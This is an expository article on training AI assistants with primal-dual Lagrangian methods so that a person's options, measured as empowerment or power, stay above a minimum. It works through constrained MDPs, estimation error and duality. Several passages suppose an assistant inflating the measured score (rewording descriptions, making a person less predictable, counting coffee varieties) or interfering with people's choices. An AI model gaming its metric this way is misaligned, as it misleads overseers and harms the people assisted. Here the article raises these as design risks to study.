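# Primal-dual Lagrangian methods for keeping a person's options above a minimum

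## Background: assistants, options and constrained decisions

An AI assistant that acts for a person also changes what that person can do next. A booking program that buys a non-refundable ticket completes its task but rules out other dates. A robot that drags a crate out of a hallway opens up the rooms behind it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, have proposed ways to measure the options a person has left and to train assistants using that measure. In one possible design, the assistant does its task as well as it can while keeping the person's options above a chosen minimum on average. Primal-dual Lagrangian methods are the usual way to train a program under such a constraint. They add the measure of options to the reward, multiplied by a weight that rises while the average is below the minimum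 and falls while it is above.

### Decisions with one goal, and decisions with limits

The standard model of an assistant is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The person being assisted is part of the assistant's environment. The state records the person's situation, and the probabilities of the next state reflect how the person tends to act.

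A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability with which the assistant takes each action. To compare two policies, one adds up the reward that each collects over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

This is the discounted return of the policy π, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training searches for the policy with the highest return.

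A single reward is awkward when a designer cares about two things and does not know how much of one to trade for the other. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) maximizes one reward while keeping other accumulated quantities within limits. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, give the common form, in which each extra quantity is a cost whose expected discounted total must stay under a ceiling. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Eitan Altman's classic book on the subject, instead uses extra rewards whose totals must reach a threshold. The two forms differ only by a minus sign, but the second is more natural for a person's options.

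In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and it depends only on the current state. If the MDP has limits, a designer must first check whether any policy satisfies them, and must also allow for policies that choose randomly between actions.

### Putting a number on options

An option score measures how many outcomes a person can bring about from a given state, either in bits or as a plain count. Othello players use a similar but cruder measure called "mobility", which is the number of moves open to a player. Other things being equal, the player with more mobility is better off.

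Counting moves is a poor way to measure options, though, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) raises both problems after giving the Othello example. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on assistants that increase a person's control over their surroundings, illustrates the first problem with a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more control than opening two usable doors that lead to different places. So it makes more sense to count distinct outcomes than actions.

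The second problem, unreliable actions, calls for more than counting. Klyubin and colleagues borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. Treat the person's action A as a message, the state S′ that follows as what arrives at the other end, and the world as the channel in between. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, the average number of bits the resulting state provides about the person's action. The maximum is over all probability distributions of the person's actions, so empowerment measures what the person could do rather than what they usually do. A can also be a sequence of actions, with S′ the state at the end. If the person's actions make no difference to the state, empowerment is zero. If each action reliably leads to its own outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the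 number of outcomes, so 2 outcomes give 1 bit and 8 give 3 bits.

Noise lowers the channel capacity. Suppose a person has two switches, and each produces its labeled outcome 90% of the time and the other switch's outcome 10% of the time. Counting the possible outcomes still gives two, or 1 bit, but the channel capacity is about 0.53 bits.

The original definition, from Klyubin and colleagues, measures an agent's control over what it can later perceive through its own sensors, so control the agent cannot perceive does not count. For example, a person can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire but cannot tell that they did. Work on assistants mostly drops this requirement. Du and colleagues use the resulting state of the world instead, which is easier for an outside assistant to work with but slightly changes the meaning.

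Researchers disagree about whether bits of channel capacity are the right thing to protect. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the goals a person can reach, which is a large part of what power means. Their alternative takes, for each goal on a list of possible goals, the discounted probability that the person, with realistic human limitations, attains it. It raises these probabilities to a power greater than one, so that two certain outcomes can count for more than a larger total probability spread over many goals, then adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. If a person can attain any one of *k* goals for certain, the result is log₂ *k*, which equals both the channel capacity and the count of options in bits. The measures differ when outcomes are uncertain or people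 make mistakes, as in most cases of practical interest.

### Why set a floor at all

Most researchers who train assistants on an option score have the assistant maximize that score, alone or alongside another reward. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the ordinary reward with a fixed weight. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly combines two rewards, so that a robot heads for its target while leaving the people around it room to act. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to language models. In its study, 18 participants preferred the empowering assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

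Maximizing empowerment has an advantage when the assistant does not know what the person wants. Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person between four heavy blocks in the middle of a grid and let an assistant move the blocks. One assistant inferred the person's goal from a list of two candidates. When the list included the true goal, the person reached it in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. When it did not, the success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time but needed 4.8 steps, and the extra steps are worthwhile only if the goal is uncertain.

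A deeper problem is that people often want things that narrow their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which scales up empowerment-maximizing assistance, describes this as perhaps the main risk of its approach. A family that has a child gives up many of the places it could otherwise go on vacation, and nobody wants an assistant that steers families away from having children for that reason. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, maximizing a version of empowerment puts a lower bound on how well the person does by their own standards. But the proof concerns an average over goals spread evenly across everything a person might want, so the bound gives no assurance to a couple who have settled on one particular goal that narrows their options.

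With a floor, the assistant gains nothing from further options as long as the average option score is above the floor, so it has no reason to talk anyone out of a choice that removes some options. When the floor binds, the assistant values options only as much as it takes to get back to the required level. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the child takes the family below the floor, the assistant again has a reason to interfere, so a great deal depends on where the designer sets the floor and whether the person has a say in it.

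The other argument for a floor is performance. In a user study of a robot that shares control with a person, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that the robot's path got longer, and so worse, as people's sense of control went up. But some settings with more automation came close to the best path while the average sense of control stayed above 3, the neutral mark on a five-point scale. Feeling in control is different from having options, and a person can have either without the other. Still, if the trade-off for options has a similar shape, a designer can get most of the performance by requiring enough options and no more, and a floor is the direct way to do that.

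Heitzig and Potham address the concern that people will lose power to machines with a single objective rather than a required minimum. Their objective gives more weight to a loss for someone with little power than to an equal loss for someone with a lot, and some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another. It also covers whole populations, whereas a minimum on one person's options does not protect anyone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how helping one person can reduce bystanders' options.

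### From a floor to a price

Write O(s) for the option score in state s, and J_O(π) for its expected value when the assistant follows policy π. The option floor, *c*, is the lowest value of J_O that the policy may produce. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_O(\pi) \ge c$$

A discounted sum of option scores grows with the horizon, so a floor in bits per step makes sense only if J_O is an average. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average per step, so a constant score of 3 bits gives an average of 3 bits. J_R can be scaled the same way without changing the ranking of policies. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the sums and scales up the floor. With γ = 0.99, a floor of 2.5 bits per step is equivalent to a floor of 250 bits on the discounted sum.

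Algorithms for reinforcement learning know how to maximize one number. The Lagrangian, a device from the general theory of constrained optimization, supplies one:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_O(\pi) - c\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrangian is the task return plus a Lagrange multiplier, λ, times the amount by which the option score exceeds the floor. If the score is below the floor, that amount is negative and the second term lowers the total.

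The multiplier λ is measured in points of task reward per bit of option score. At λ = 3, a policy that leaves the person half a bit short of the floor loses 1.5 points, and an assistant maximizing L will give up as many as 3 points of task reward to gain one more bit for the person. At λ = 0, the assistant considers only the task. The floor *c* doesn't affect which policy is best at a given λ, because the term −λc is the same for every policy. It affects the choice only through λ, which depends on whether the policy falls short of the floor.

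The original problem can be recovered from L by supposing that an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy misses the floor, the opponent can raise λ without limit, and L falls without limit. If the policy meets the floor, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which leaves J_R. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest task return among those that meet the floor. This argument requires the policy to be chosen before λ. In practice, training cannot search all policies against an opponent that responds instantly, so it uses a value of λ that has to be found.

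A primal-dual method finds the multiplier by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy for the current multiplier (the "primal" step), then raises the multiplier if the option score came out below the floor or lowers it if the score came out above (the "dual" step). This is much like a government adjusting a carbon tax every year to hit an emissions cap.

### A two-action example

Suppose that in every round an assistant chooses between the same two actions. The shortcut earns a high reward but leaves the person few options, while the open action earns less and leaves the person many.

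| Action | Task reward | Options left to the person | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Open action | 6 | 8 | 3 bits |

The option floor is 2.5 bits.

The rounds do not affect each other. Each offers the same two actions with the same consequences, and a shortcut taken in one round takes nothing away from the person in the next. In MDP terms, there is one decision state, and the process always returns to it. A policy is a single number, the probability of taking the shortcut. Real assistance is seldom like this, because closed options tend to stay closed. The example leaves that out to isolate the arithmetic of rewards, bits and Lagrange multipliers.

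A floor of 2.5 bits corresponds to about 5.7 equally available options. Neither action provides that number, so the figure makes sense only as an average. An assistant that always takes the shortcut breaks the floor, while one that always takes the open action exceeds it by half a bit. Because the floor applies to the expected score under the whole policy, an assistant can take the shortcut in some rounds and still meet it.

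### What evidence there is

The mathematics of CMDPs is decades old, and researchers have run many experiments on constrained reinforcement learning, mostly with simulated robots and games. Human empowerment has been studied separately, in some cases with real users. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an assistant with a primal-dual method under a floor on a person's option score. Results from constrained reinforcement learning are good evidence about how multipliers behave in training, but only indirect evidence about what would happen to people's options.

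The closest related work is in shared autonomy, where a person and a program steer the same machine. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) trained a copilot to earn as much reward as possible while overriding the pilot no more than a set share of the time, using a multiplier that adjusted automatically during training. The pilots were simulated players of *Lunar Lander* and *Super Mario Bros*. The copilot helped them a good deal, but it tended to intervene often whatever the limit, and the method could not handle a user who wanted very few interventions. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to protect people with such a multiplier. Overrides are also an imperfect measure of options, because a copilot that never intervenes can still let the pilot reach a state with only one way out, while a single well-timed override can preserve many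 options.

Schaff and Walter swap the roles. Their assistant makes the smallest corrections it can to the person's control inputs, subject to a floor on a general reward that does not depend on the person's goal. In their experiments, that reward represented not crashing. A multiplier enforces the floor, and the person still chooses where to fly. In tests with human and simulated pilots, the assistant greatly improved landings. So real people have used an assistant built with a multiplier, but its floor guarded against crashes and set no minimum on the pilot's options. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) also constrains an empowerment-type quantity and trains with primal and dual updates, but the empowerment belongs to the learning program, and the constraint governs which features of a video image the program encodes.

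A program can count the overrides in these experiments exactly, but an option score is an estimate, and often a rough one. Du and colleagues found existing ways of computing empowerment too slow for training with live users, so they replaced it with the spread of end states across simulated futures. In their grid experiments the replacement nearly always worked, but the person took longer to reach the goal, and the assistant occasionally blocked it. A multiplier trained on such an estimate would enforce a floor on the estimate, and the person's actual options could still fall below that floor.

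## Writing the person's options as a constraint

The simplest option floor treats the person's options as a second reward. Before training, the designer assigns each state *s* a fixed option score, O(s). The floor applies to the expected discounted total of that score. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count a limit on an expected total among the most popular. One reason is that such a total has the same structure as the return. If both totals use the same discount factor, then for any weight λ

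$$J_{R+\lambda O}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) + \lambda\, J_O(\pi)$$

So for a given multiplier, the designer can give R + λO to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as a single reward. The identity fails if R and O have different discount factors, and the program then has to estimate the two totals separately. A designer may well want different discount factors when, for example, a booking takes minutes to make but a non-refundable ticket may restrict the person for months.

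Many algorithms are written for a cost with a ceiling, and Wachi and colleagues use costs between 0 and 1. An option score fits that format if the cost is the fraction of the maximum possible bits that the person lacks. In the two-action example, the maximum is 3 bits, so the open action has a cost of 0 and the shortcut has a cost of 2/3. The floor of 2.5 bits becomes a ceiling of 1/6 on the average cost.

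The same total can be written using the occupancy measure, d(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) includes a proof of the standard result that the value of any fixed reward is a weighted sum over these shares. For options this gives

$$J_O(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, O(s)$$

The policy affects only the weights, so if a policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two other policies, its option score lies exactly halfway between their scores. All the simple arithmetic about mixing shortcuts and open actions depends on this.

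### Bits or a plain count

A designer who wants the person to have about 5.7 options can write the minimum as 2.5 bits or as 2^2.5 ≈ 5.66 options, but the two constraints produce different assistants.

Let *p* be the share of rounds in which the assistant takes the open action. The average score in bits is 3p + 1(1 − p), which reaches 2.5 when p is 0.75. The average count is 8p + 2(1 − p), which reaches 5.66 when p is only 0.61.

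| Floor | Open action | Average options | Average bits | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 bits | 75% | 6.50 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| 5.66 options | 61% | 5.66 | 2.22 | 7.56 |

The difference arises because a logarithm grows more slowly as its argument gets larger. Going from one option to two adds one bit, and so does going from 8 to 16, though the second step adds eight times as many options. The average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets a floor in bits also meets the matching floor as a count, but a policy that meets the count floor can miss the floor in bits.

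The gap can be much wider than in the example. Suppose an assistant leaves the person one option in 95% of rounds and 100 options in the rest. The average count is 5.95, which satisfies the floor of 5.66, but the average in bits is 0.33. A count suits cases where each extra option is worth as much as the last. Bits are better for protecting a person from being left with almost nothing, although the constraint is still only on their average.

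A count also ignores how likely each outcome is. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained one program to increase the choices of another, the "leader". One of their measures, "discrete choice", is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. Another, "entropic choice", is the entropy, in bits, of the leader's final state, which is at most the base-2 logarithm of the count. If the leader ends up in one state 99% of the time and the remaining 1% is split evenly among seven others, the count is 8, which has a logarithm of 3 bits, but the entropy is about 0.11 bits.

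Entropy is easier to estimate than channel capacity in large environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues could learn it from observation alone, whereas estimating another agent's channel capacity requires a simulator and knowledge of that agent's possible actions. But entropy does not distinguish variation caused by a person's choices from variation caused by noise or by other agents. If the state includes the assistant's own position, the assistant could raise the entropy just by moving around. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the entropy that remains once the assistant's actions are known. An option floor based on entropy would need the same correction.

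### Goal-directed empowerment, the mirror image

In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani reverse the roles of task and options, so that a program maximizes its own empowerment while keeping task performance above a minimum. Their method doesn't involve a person, but it is one of the few worked-out methods that combine empowerment and task reward through a constraint.

In a state *s*, the program considers every possible sequence *a* of a fixed number of actions. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it carries out the sequence and then acts as well as possible. The program looks for the probability distribution over sequences that solves

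$$\max_{P(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s, A)] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

where S′ is the state after the sequence and Q̄ₛ is the threshold for state *s*. Without the threshold, the answer would be ordinary empowerment, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes by repeated adjustment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani extend that algorithm as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
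2. For each sequence, compute D(a), a measure of how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome over all sequences.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by exp(D(a) + μₛ Q(s, a)), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate of empowerment barely changes.

A sequence is more probable if it leads somewhere distinctive or has a high return. Each state has its own multiplier μₛ, which sets the balance between the two. If the distribution at μₛ = 0 meets the threshold, the multiplier stays at zero. Otherwise, the program searches numerically for the positive value at which the average action-value equals the threshold. If no such value exists, the threshold cannot be met in that state.

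In the two-action example, both problems lead the assistant to take the open action in 75% of rounds, whether it maximizes options subject to an average task reward of at least 7 or maximizes reward subject to a floor of 2.5 bits on options.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani considered a single threshold for all states but rejected it because it constrains only an average, so it does not determine how the program should act in any particular state. They saw no obvious way to divide the requirement among states, especially since empowerment varies from state to state and a different mix of actions achieves it in each. The same objection applies to an option floor on J_O, because the optimizer determines where the person gets options.

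But separate thresholds were also hard to choose. A uniform rule, such as allowing the same loss of reward everywhere, would have produced adjustments that were hard to compare across states. So in the experiments every state had the same multiplier, and the thresholds were whatever resulted from it. The multiplier was easier to set than the thresholds, which is a problem for the usual argument for constraints, because that argument assumes a designer knows the right threshold and not the right multiplier.

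The experiments used small grid worlds in which the program lost one point per step. In one grid, with a multiplier of zero, the program averaged 1.93 bits of empowerment and its expected return was 1.78 points below the best possible. As the multiplier rose, both the empowerment and the shortfall in return fell towards zero. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where options are few. With a multiplier of 0.03, the program stopped at the entrance and stayed there. At 0.04 it stopped one cell further in, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. A program that gives options enough weight may never finish its task, so a designer who protects a person's options this way should check that the task still gets done.

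### Power as the chance of reaching goals

The discounted probabilities in Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power follow a simple recursion. Each goal *g* is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The capability C_g(s), meaning the person's discounted probability of attaining *g* from state *s*, is 1 if *g* already holds in *s* and 0 if the process has ended without it. In every other state,

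$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right]$$

where γ_h, a little below 1, discounts goals that take longer to reach. The expectation depends on how the person would act if they wanted *g*, how other people act, and how the assistant acts. The person's score is then

$$O(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^\zeta, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Each goal that the person can attain immediately and with certainty adds 1 to the sum, so *k* such goals and no others give log₂ *k* bits. Delay reduces the score. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, eight goals that the person is certain to attain, each ten steps away, give 2.71 bits instead of 3.

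The exponent ζ makes reliable goals count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favor 2 partly because it makes scores symmetric. The score is log₂ *k* if a person can choose freely among *k* outcomes, and −log₂ *k* if chance picks one of them with equal probability and the person has no influence. A score can be negative only if no goal on the list already holds, but negative scores lower an average. A round in which chance picks among eight outcomes would count as −3 bits, rather than the zero that channel capacity would give, so the assistant would need more good rounds to make up for it.

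The measures give different scores even in simple situations. The table shows the scores in bits for two such situations, ignoring discounting. In the first, a person uses each of the two earlier switches equally often, and the switches go wrong 10% of the time. In the second, a person has eight reliable doors but always goes through the same one. "Effective empowerment", the measure used in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, is the information that the person's actual actions carry about what follows.

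| Measure | Two unreliable switches | Eight doors, one used |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice, as bits | 1.00 | 0 |
| Entropic choice | 1.00 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment | 0.53 | 0 |
| Channel capacity | 0.53 | 3 |
| Heitzig–Potham power, ζ = 2 | 0.70 | 3 |

The measures that give zero for the doors are based on what the person usually does. If the constraint puts a floor on one of these measures, a person with settled habits looks as if they have no options, and an assistant could raise the score by making them behave less predictably. Channel capacity and the Heitzig–Potham measure depend on what would happen if the person acted differently, which is closer to what "having options" normally means. But an assistant cannot learn what would happen at the other doors just by watching a person who always takes the same one.

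Heitzig and Potham suggest either maximizing the long-term, population-wide version of their measure or using it as a constraint. One version of the constraint would require an assistant to keep long-term power from falling below its starting level, though they warn that this might be impossible. Another would allow an action only if expected long-term power afterwards is at least as good as if power stayed at today's level forever. Both use a comparison to the present instead of a fixed number of bits. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a number, but someone who starts with few options is guaranteed only a few. So far Heitzig and Potham have analyzed the measure only in small theoretical examples, and they plan to develop ways of estimating it in larger settings.

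### Scores that depend on the assistant

Suppose a person stands in front of four locked doors and the assistant has the keys. If the assistant will open whichever door the person asks for, the person has four options, or 2 bits. If it ignores requests, the person has no choice and the score is 0. The state of the world is the same in both cases, but the assistant's future policy differs, and the expectation in Heitzig and Potham's formula includes that policy. Effective empowerment also depends on it, as does channel capacity whenever the assistant acts between the person's action and the outcome.

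Unlike a fixed reward, such a score O(s) changes with the policy, as do the weights in the sum over the occupancy measure, so the total is no longer linear in that measure. Suppose a person can press button A or button B. One assistant opens door A for button A and door B for button B, and another does the reverse. Each gives a person who knows the rule 1 bit of channel capacity. If an assistant instead tosses a coin before each press to choose between the rules, and doesn't tell the person the result, the buttons have no predictable effect and the capacity is zero. With a fixed score, mixing two policies that each score 1 bit would always give 1 bit. This nonlinearity affects whether the multiplier formulation can reach the best policy that meets the floor.

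Heitzig and Potham connect the problem with performative reinforcement learning, where the environment changes in response to the policy in use. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. If these respond smoothly enough, repeated retraining with a suitable smoothing term in the objective leads to a stable policy, one that would not change if retrained in the environment it produces. However, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy may not be the best one, and that earlier methods all aimed at stability.

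For an option score, the corresponding procedure is to compute O(s) for the current assistant, freeze it, train a new assistant against the frozen score, and repeat. This can go wrong in the locked-doors example. If the current assistant ignores requests, the person has no options in front of the doors according to the frozen score. Learning to open doors on request would not change that score, so the new assistant may never learn it, even though the score there would be 2 bits with a helpful assistant. Retraining may also never converge. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried to make their method self-consistent by repeatedly recomputing action-values from the new policy and then empowerment from the new action-values. The result oscillated, so they gave up on self-consistency and kept the action-values fixed.

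The designer could avoid the difficulty by computing the score once, with an assistant that does nothing. The score is then a fixed reward again, which keeps the mathematics simple, but it gives the assistant no credit for being reliable. When the score depends on the policy, an assistant can increase a person's options by committing to respond predictably, because the person can then plan around it. Heitzig and Potham prove, for a simplified case with one perfectly rational person, that an assistant maximizing their measure never loses by committing to the right policy in advance and usually gains.

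### The floor that training enforces

An assistant that must keep a person's options above a minimum needs an accurate score for those options, not just one that ranks policies correctly, because training compares the score with a fixed number. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about safety costs. A poor estimate of reward can still improve a policy as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But if the true cost is just under its limit and the estimate is just over, the multiplier moves in the wrong direction.

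Some methods of estimating empowerment were designed for maximization and don't determine its absolute level. The estimate in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* may be off by an unknown additive constant. The constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the estimate, but it shifts a floor by the same amount. If every score in the two-action example is 0.3 bits too high, a floor of 2.5 bits is really a floor of 2.2, and the assistant takes the open action in 60% of rounds rather than 75%. Confusing units can cause a larger error. Estimators of this kind often use natural logarithms, and 2.5 natural units are 3.6 bits, more than either action provides.

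*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) develops a related estimator for programs that act through text. In small text-based games where the true value could also be computed, the estimates had rank correlations with it between 0.80 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the estimator can tell high empowerment from low, but weak evidence that it gets the level right, since a rank correlation stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount. Song and colleagues also note that training with a limited number of comparison examples can bias the estimates.

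Song and colleagues built the estimator because simple counting is unreliable for text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a counting method treats them as two. When the team reworded the descriptions in their games, the counting method's errors grew much larger, while their estimator stayed fairly accurate. If the minimum were set on a raw count of outcomes, an assistant that writes its own descriptions could seem to offer more options just by varying its wording.

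Random errors are also a problem, even if they average out to zero, because training picks the policy with the best score, and that score may be an overestimate. Imagine eight policies that each leave the person 2.3 bits, estimated with independent errors of typical size 0.2 bits. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 2.58 bits on average, so the chosen policy appears to meet a floor of 2.5 bits when none of them does. Wu and colleagues observed this kind of optimism on two example control tasks, where a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, combined with a multiplier, badly underestimated its costs and did not stay within its limits.

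Their remedy was to train several estimators from different random initial weights and act on a cautious combination of the estimates. For a cost, this is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For an option score, it would be the average minus such a multiple, so the assistant would have to stay further above the floor where the estimators disagree more. The extra caution reduces task reward somewhat. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) similarly adds a safety margin to the constraint, but shrinks the margin as learning proceeds to limit the lost reward.

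High floors are harder to verify than low ones. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that the number of samples needed for a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information grows exponentially with the bound, if the bound must hold for any underlying distribution. By its formula, doubling the data raises the highest value one can certify by at most 2 bits. This hardly matters for a floor of 2.5 bits, but a measure covering long sequences of actions might reach dozens of bits. A designer who knows more about the environment can exceed this limit, but the guarantee then relies on that knowledge.

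The score can also be wrong because the designer's model of the person is wrong. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models of imperfect choice, a person gives the option they want a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1, then picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. With β = 2, this person picks what they want 88% of the time from a menu of two, but only 51% of the time from a menu of eight. With ζ = 2, the shortcut is worth 0.63 bits to them and the open action 1.08. A designer who assumed perfect choice would believe that the 75% mix gives this person 2.5 bits, when it gives 0.97. Even with a corrected model, no single menu could meet a floor of 2.5 bits for this person, because the score peaks at about 1.09 bits with six options and falls as the menu grows.

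The list of goals can also introduce errors. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may appear in many more variations than others. If the list treats eight kinds of coffee as eight goals, an assistant that controls a coffee machine can supply 3 bits while leaving the person no say in anything else. A cautious combination of estimators does not guard against this, because estimators that share a list, or a wrong model of the person, will agree.

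## Why the multiplier formulation can lose nothing, and when it does

A multiplier replaces the minimum on a person's options with a weighted term in the assistant's training objective. If every state has a fixed and accurate option score, then under mild conditions, training with the right weight loses nothing compared with enforcing the minimum directly. These conditions can fail in cases that matter for people's options, for instance when those options depend on how predictably the assistant behaves. The assistant might then miss the best behavior that the minimum allows.

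### The dual function

The earlier argument for the Lagrangian fixed the policy first and let an opponent choose λ afterwards. Training reverses the order. For a given λ, it looks for the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian, and the value of that policy is the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \bigl[J_R(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_O(\pi) - c)\bigr]$$

P* is the highest task return of any policy that meets the floor. D(λ) is never below P*. The policy that achieves P* has an option score of at least *c*, so the term with λ is zero or positive and the policy's Lagrangian is at least P*. D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is also at least P*.

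So every multiplier gives an upper bound on what the assistant can earn. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, D*, and the duality gap is D* − P*.

In the two-action example, always taking the shortcut gives a Lagrangian of 10 − 1.5λ, because the shortcut falls 1.5 bits short of the floor. Always taking the open action gives 6 + 0.5λ. A mix gives a weighted average of these two values, which never exceeds the larger one, so the dual function is the larger one.

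| λ | Always shortcut | Always open | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 2, so no policy that meets the floor can earn more than 7. The earlier mix, which takes the open action in 75% of rounds, meets the floor and earns 7, so it is optimal. Therefore D* = P* = 7, and the gap is zero.

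On a graph with λ along the bottom, each policy is a straight line with slope J_O − *c*, and the dual function D(λ) is the height of the highest line at each λ. This function is always convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. With one floor, the outer search is over the single number λ, even though the policy may have millions of adjustable weights. But finding D(λ) exactly at even one λ requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

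### Why the gap is zero

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero, as in the example, whenever the rewards and scores are bounded and some policy beats the floor by a positive margin (Slater's condition). In the example, always taking the open action beats the floor by half a bit.

The result doesn't follow from standard convex optimization theory, because returns are not concave in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a door opens only if the assistant takes the right action twice in a row. One policy always takes the right action, and another never does. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that takes it half the time at each step, so the door opens in only 25% of rounds, less than the 50% average for the two original policies.

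The proof gets around this by averaging occupancy measures instead of probabilities. For any two policies, every weighted average of their occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. To find that policy, average the two measures and, in each state, take each action in proportion to its averaged share:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

In the door example, the averaged policy takes the right action half the time at the first step. Only the policy that always takes the right action reaches the second step, so the averaged policy always takes the right action there. The door therefore opens in 50% of rounds, as it should. In mathematical terms, the set of occupancy measures is convex. Averaging two occupancy measures also averages their task returns and, as noted earlier, their option scores.

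Let P(*c*) be the best task return under a floor of *c*. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two floors, *c*₁ and *c*₂, gives a policy with an option score of at least (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 and a task return of exactly [P(*c*₁) + P(*c*₂)]/2. The best policy for the floor (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 must therefore return at least as much. The same holds for any other weights, so P(*c*) is concave, meaning the curve never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points.

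A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at *c* and lies on or above it everywhere else. P(c) cannot rise as the floor gets higher, so the line slopes downward or is flat. Call its slope −λ*. For every policy π,

$$J_R(\pi) \le P\bigl(J_O(\pi)\bigr) \le P(c) - \lambda^*\bigl(J_O(\pi) - c\bigr)$$

The first inequality holds because π is one of the policies that meet a floor of J_O(π), and the second because the line lies above the curve. Moving the last term to the left shows that the Lagrangian of every policy at λ* is at most P(c), which is P*. So D(λ*) is at most P*, and since it also cannot be less, the two are equal.

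Slater's condition requires that some policy exceed the floor *c*. This rules out a vertical line at *c*, where the slope would be infinite and no finite multiplier would correspond to it. A concave curve can become infinitely steep only at the end of its range, and *c* is not at the end if some policy exceeds it.

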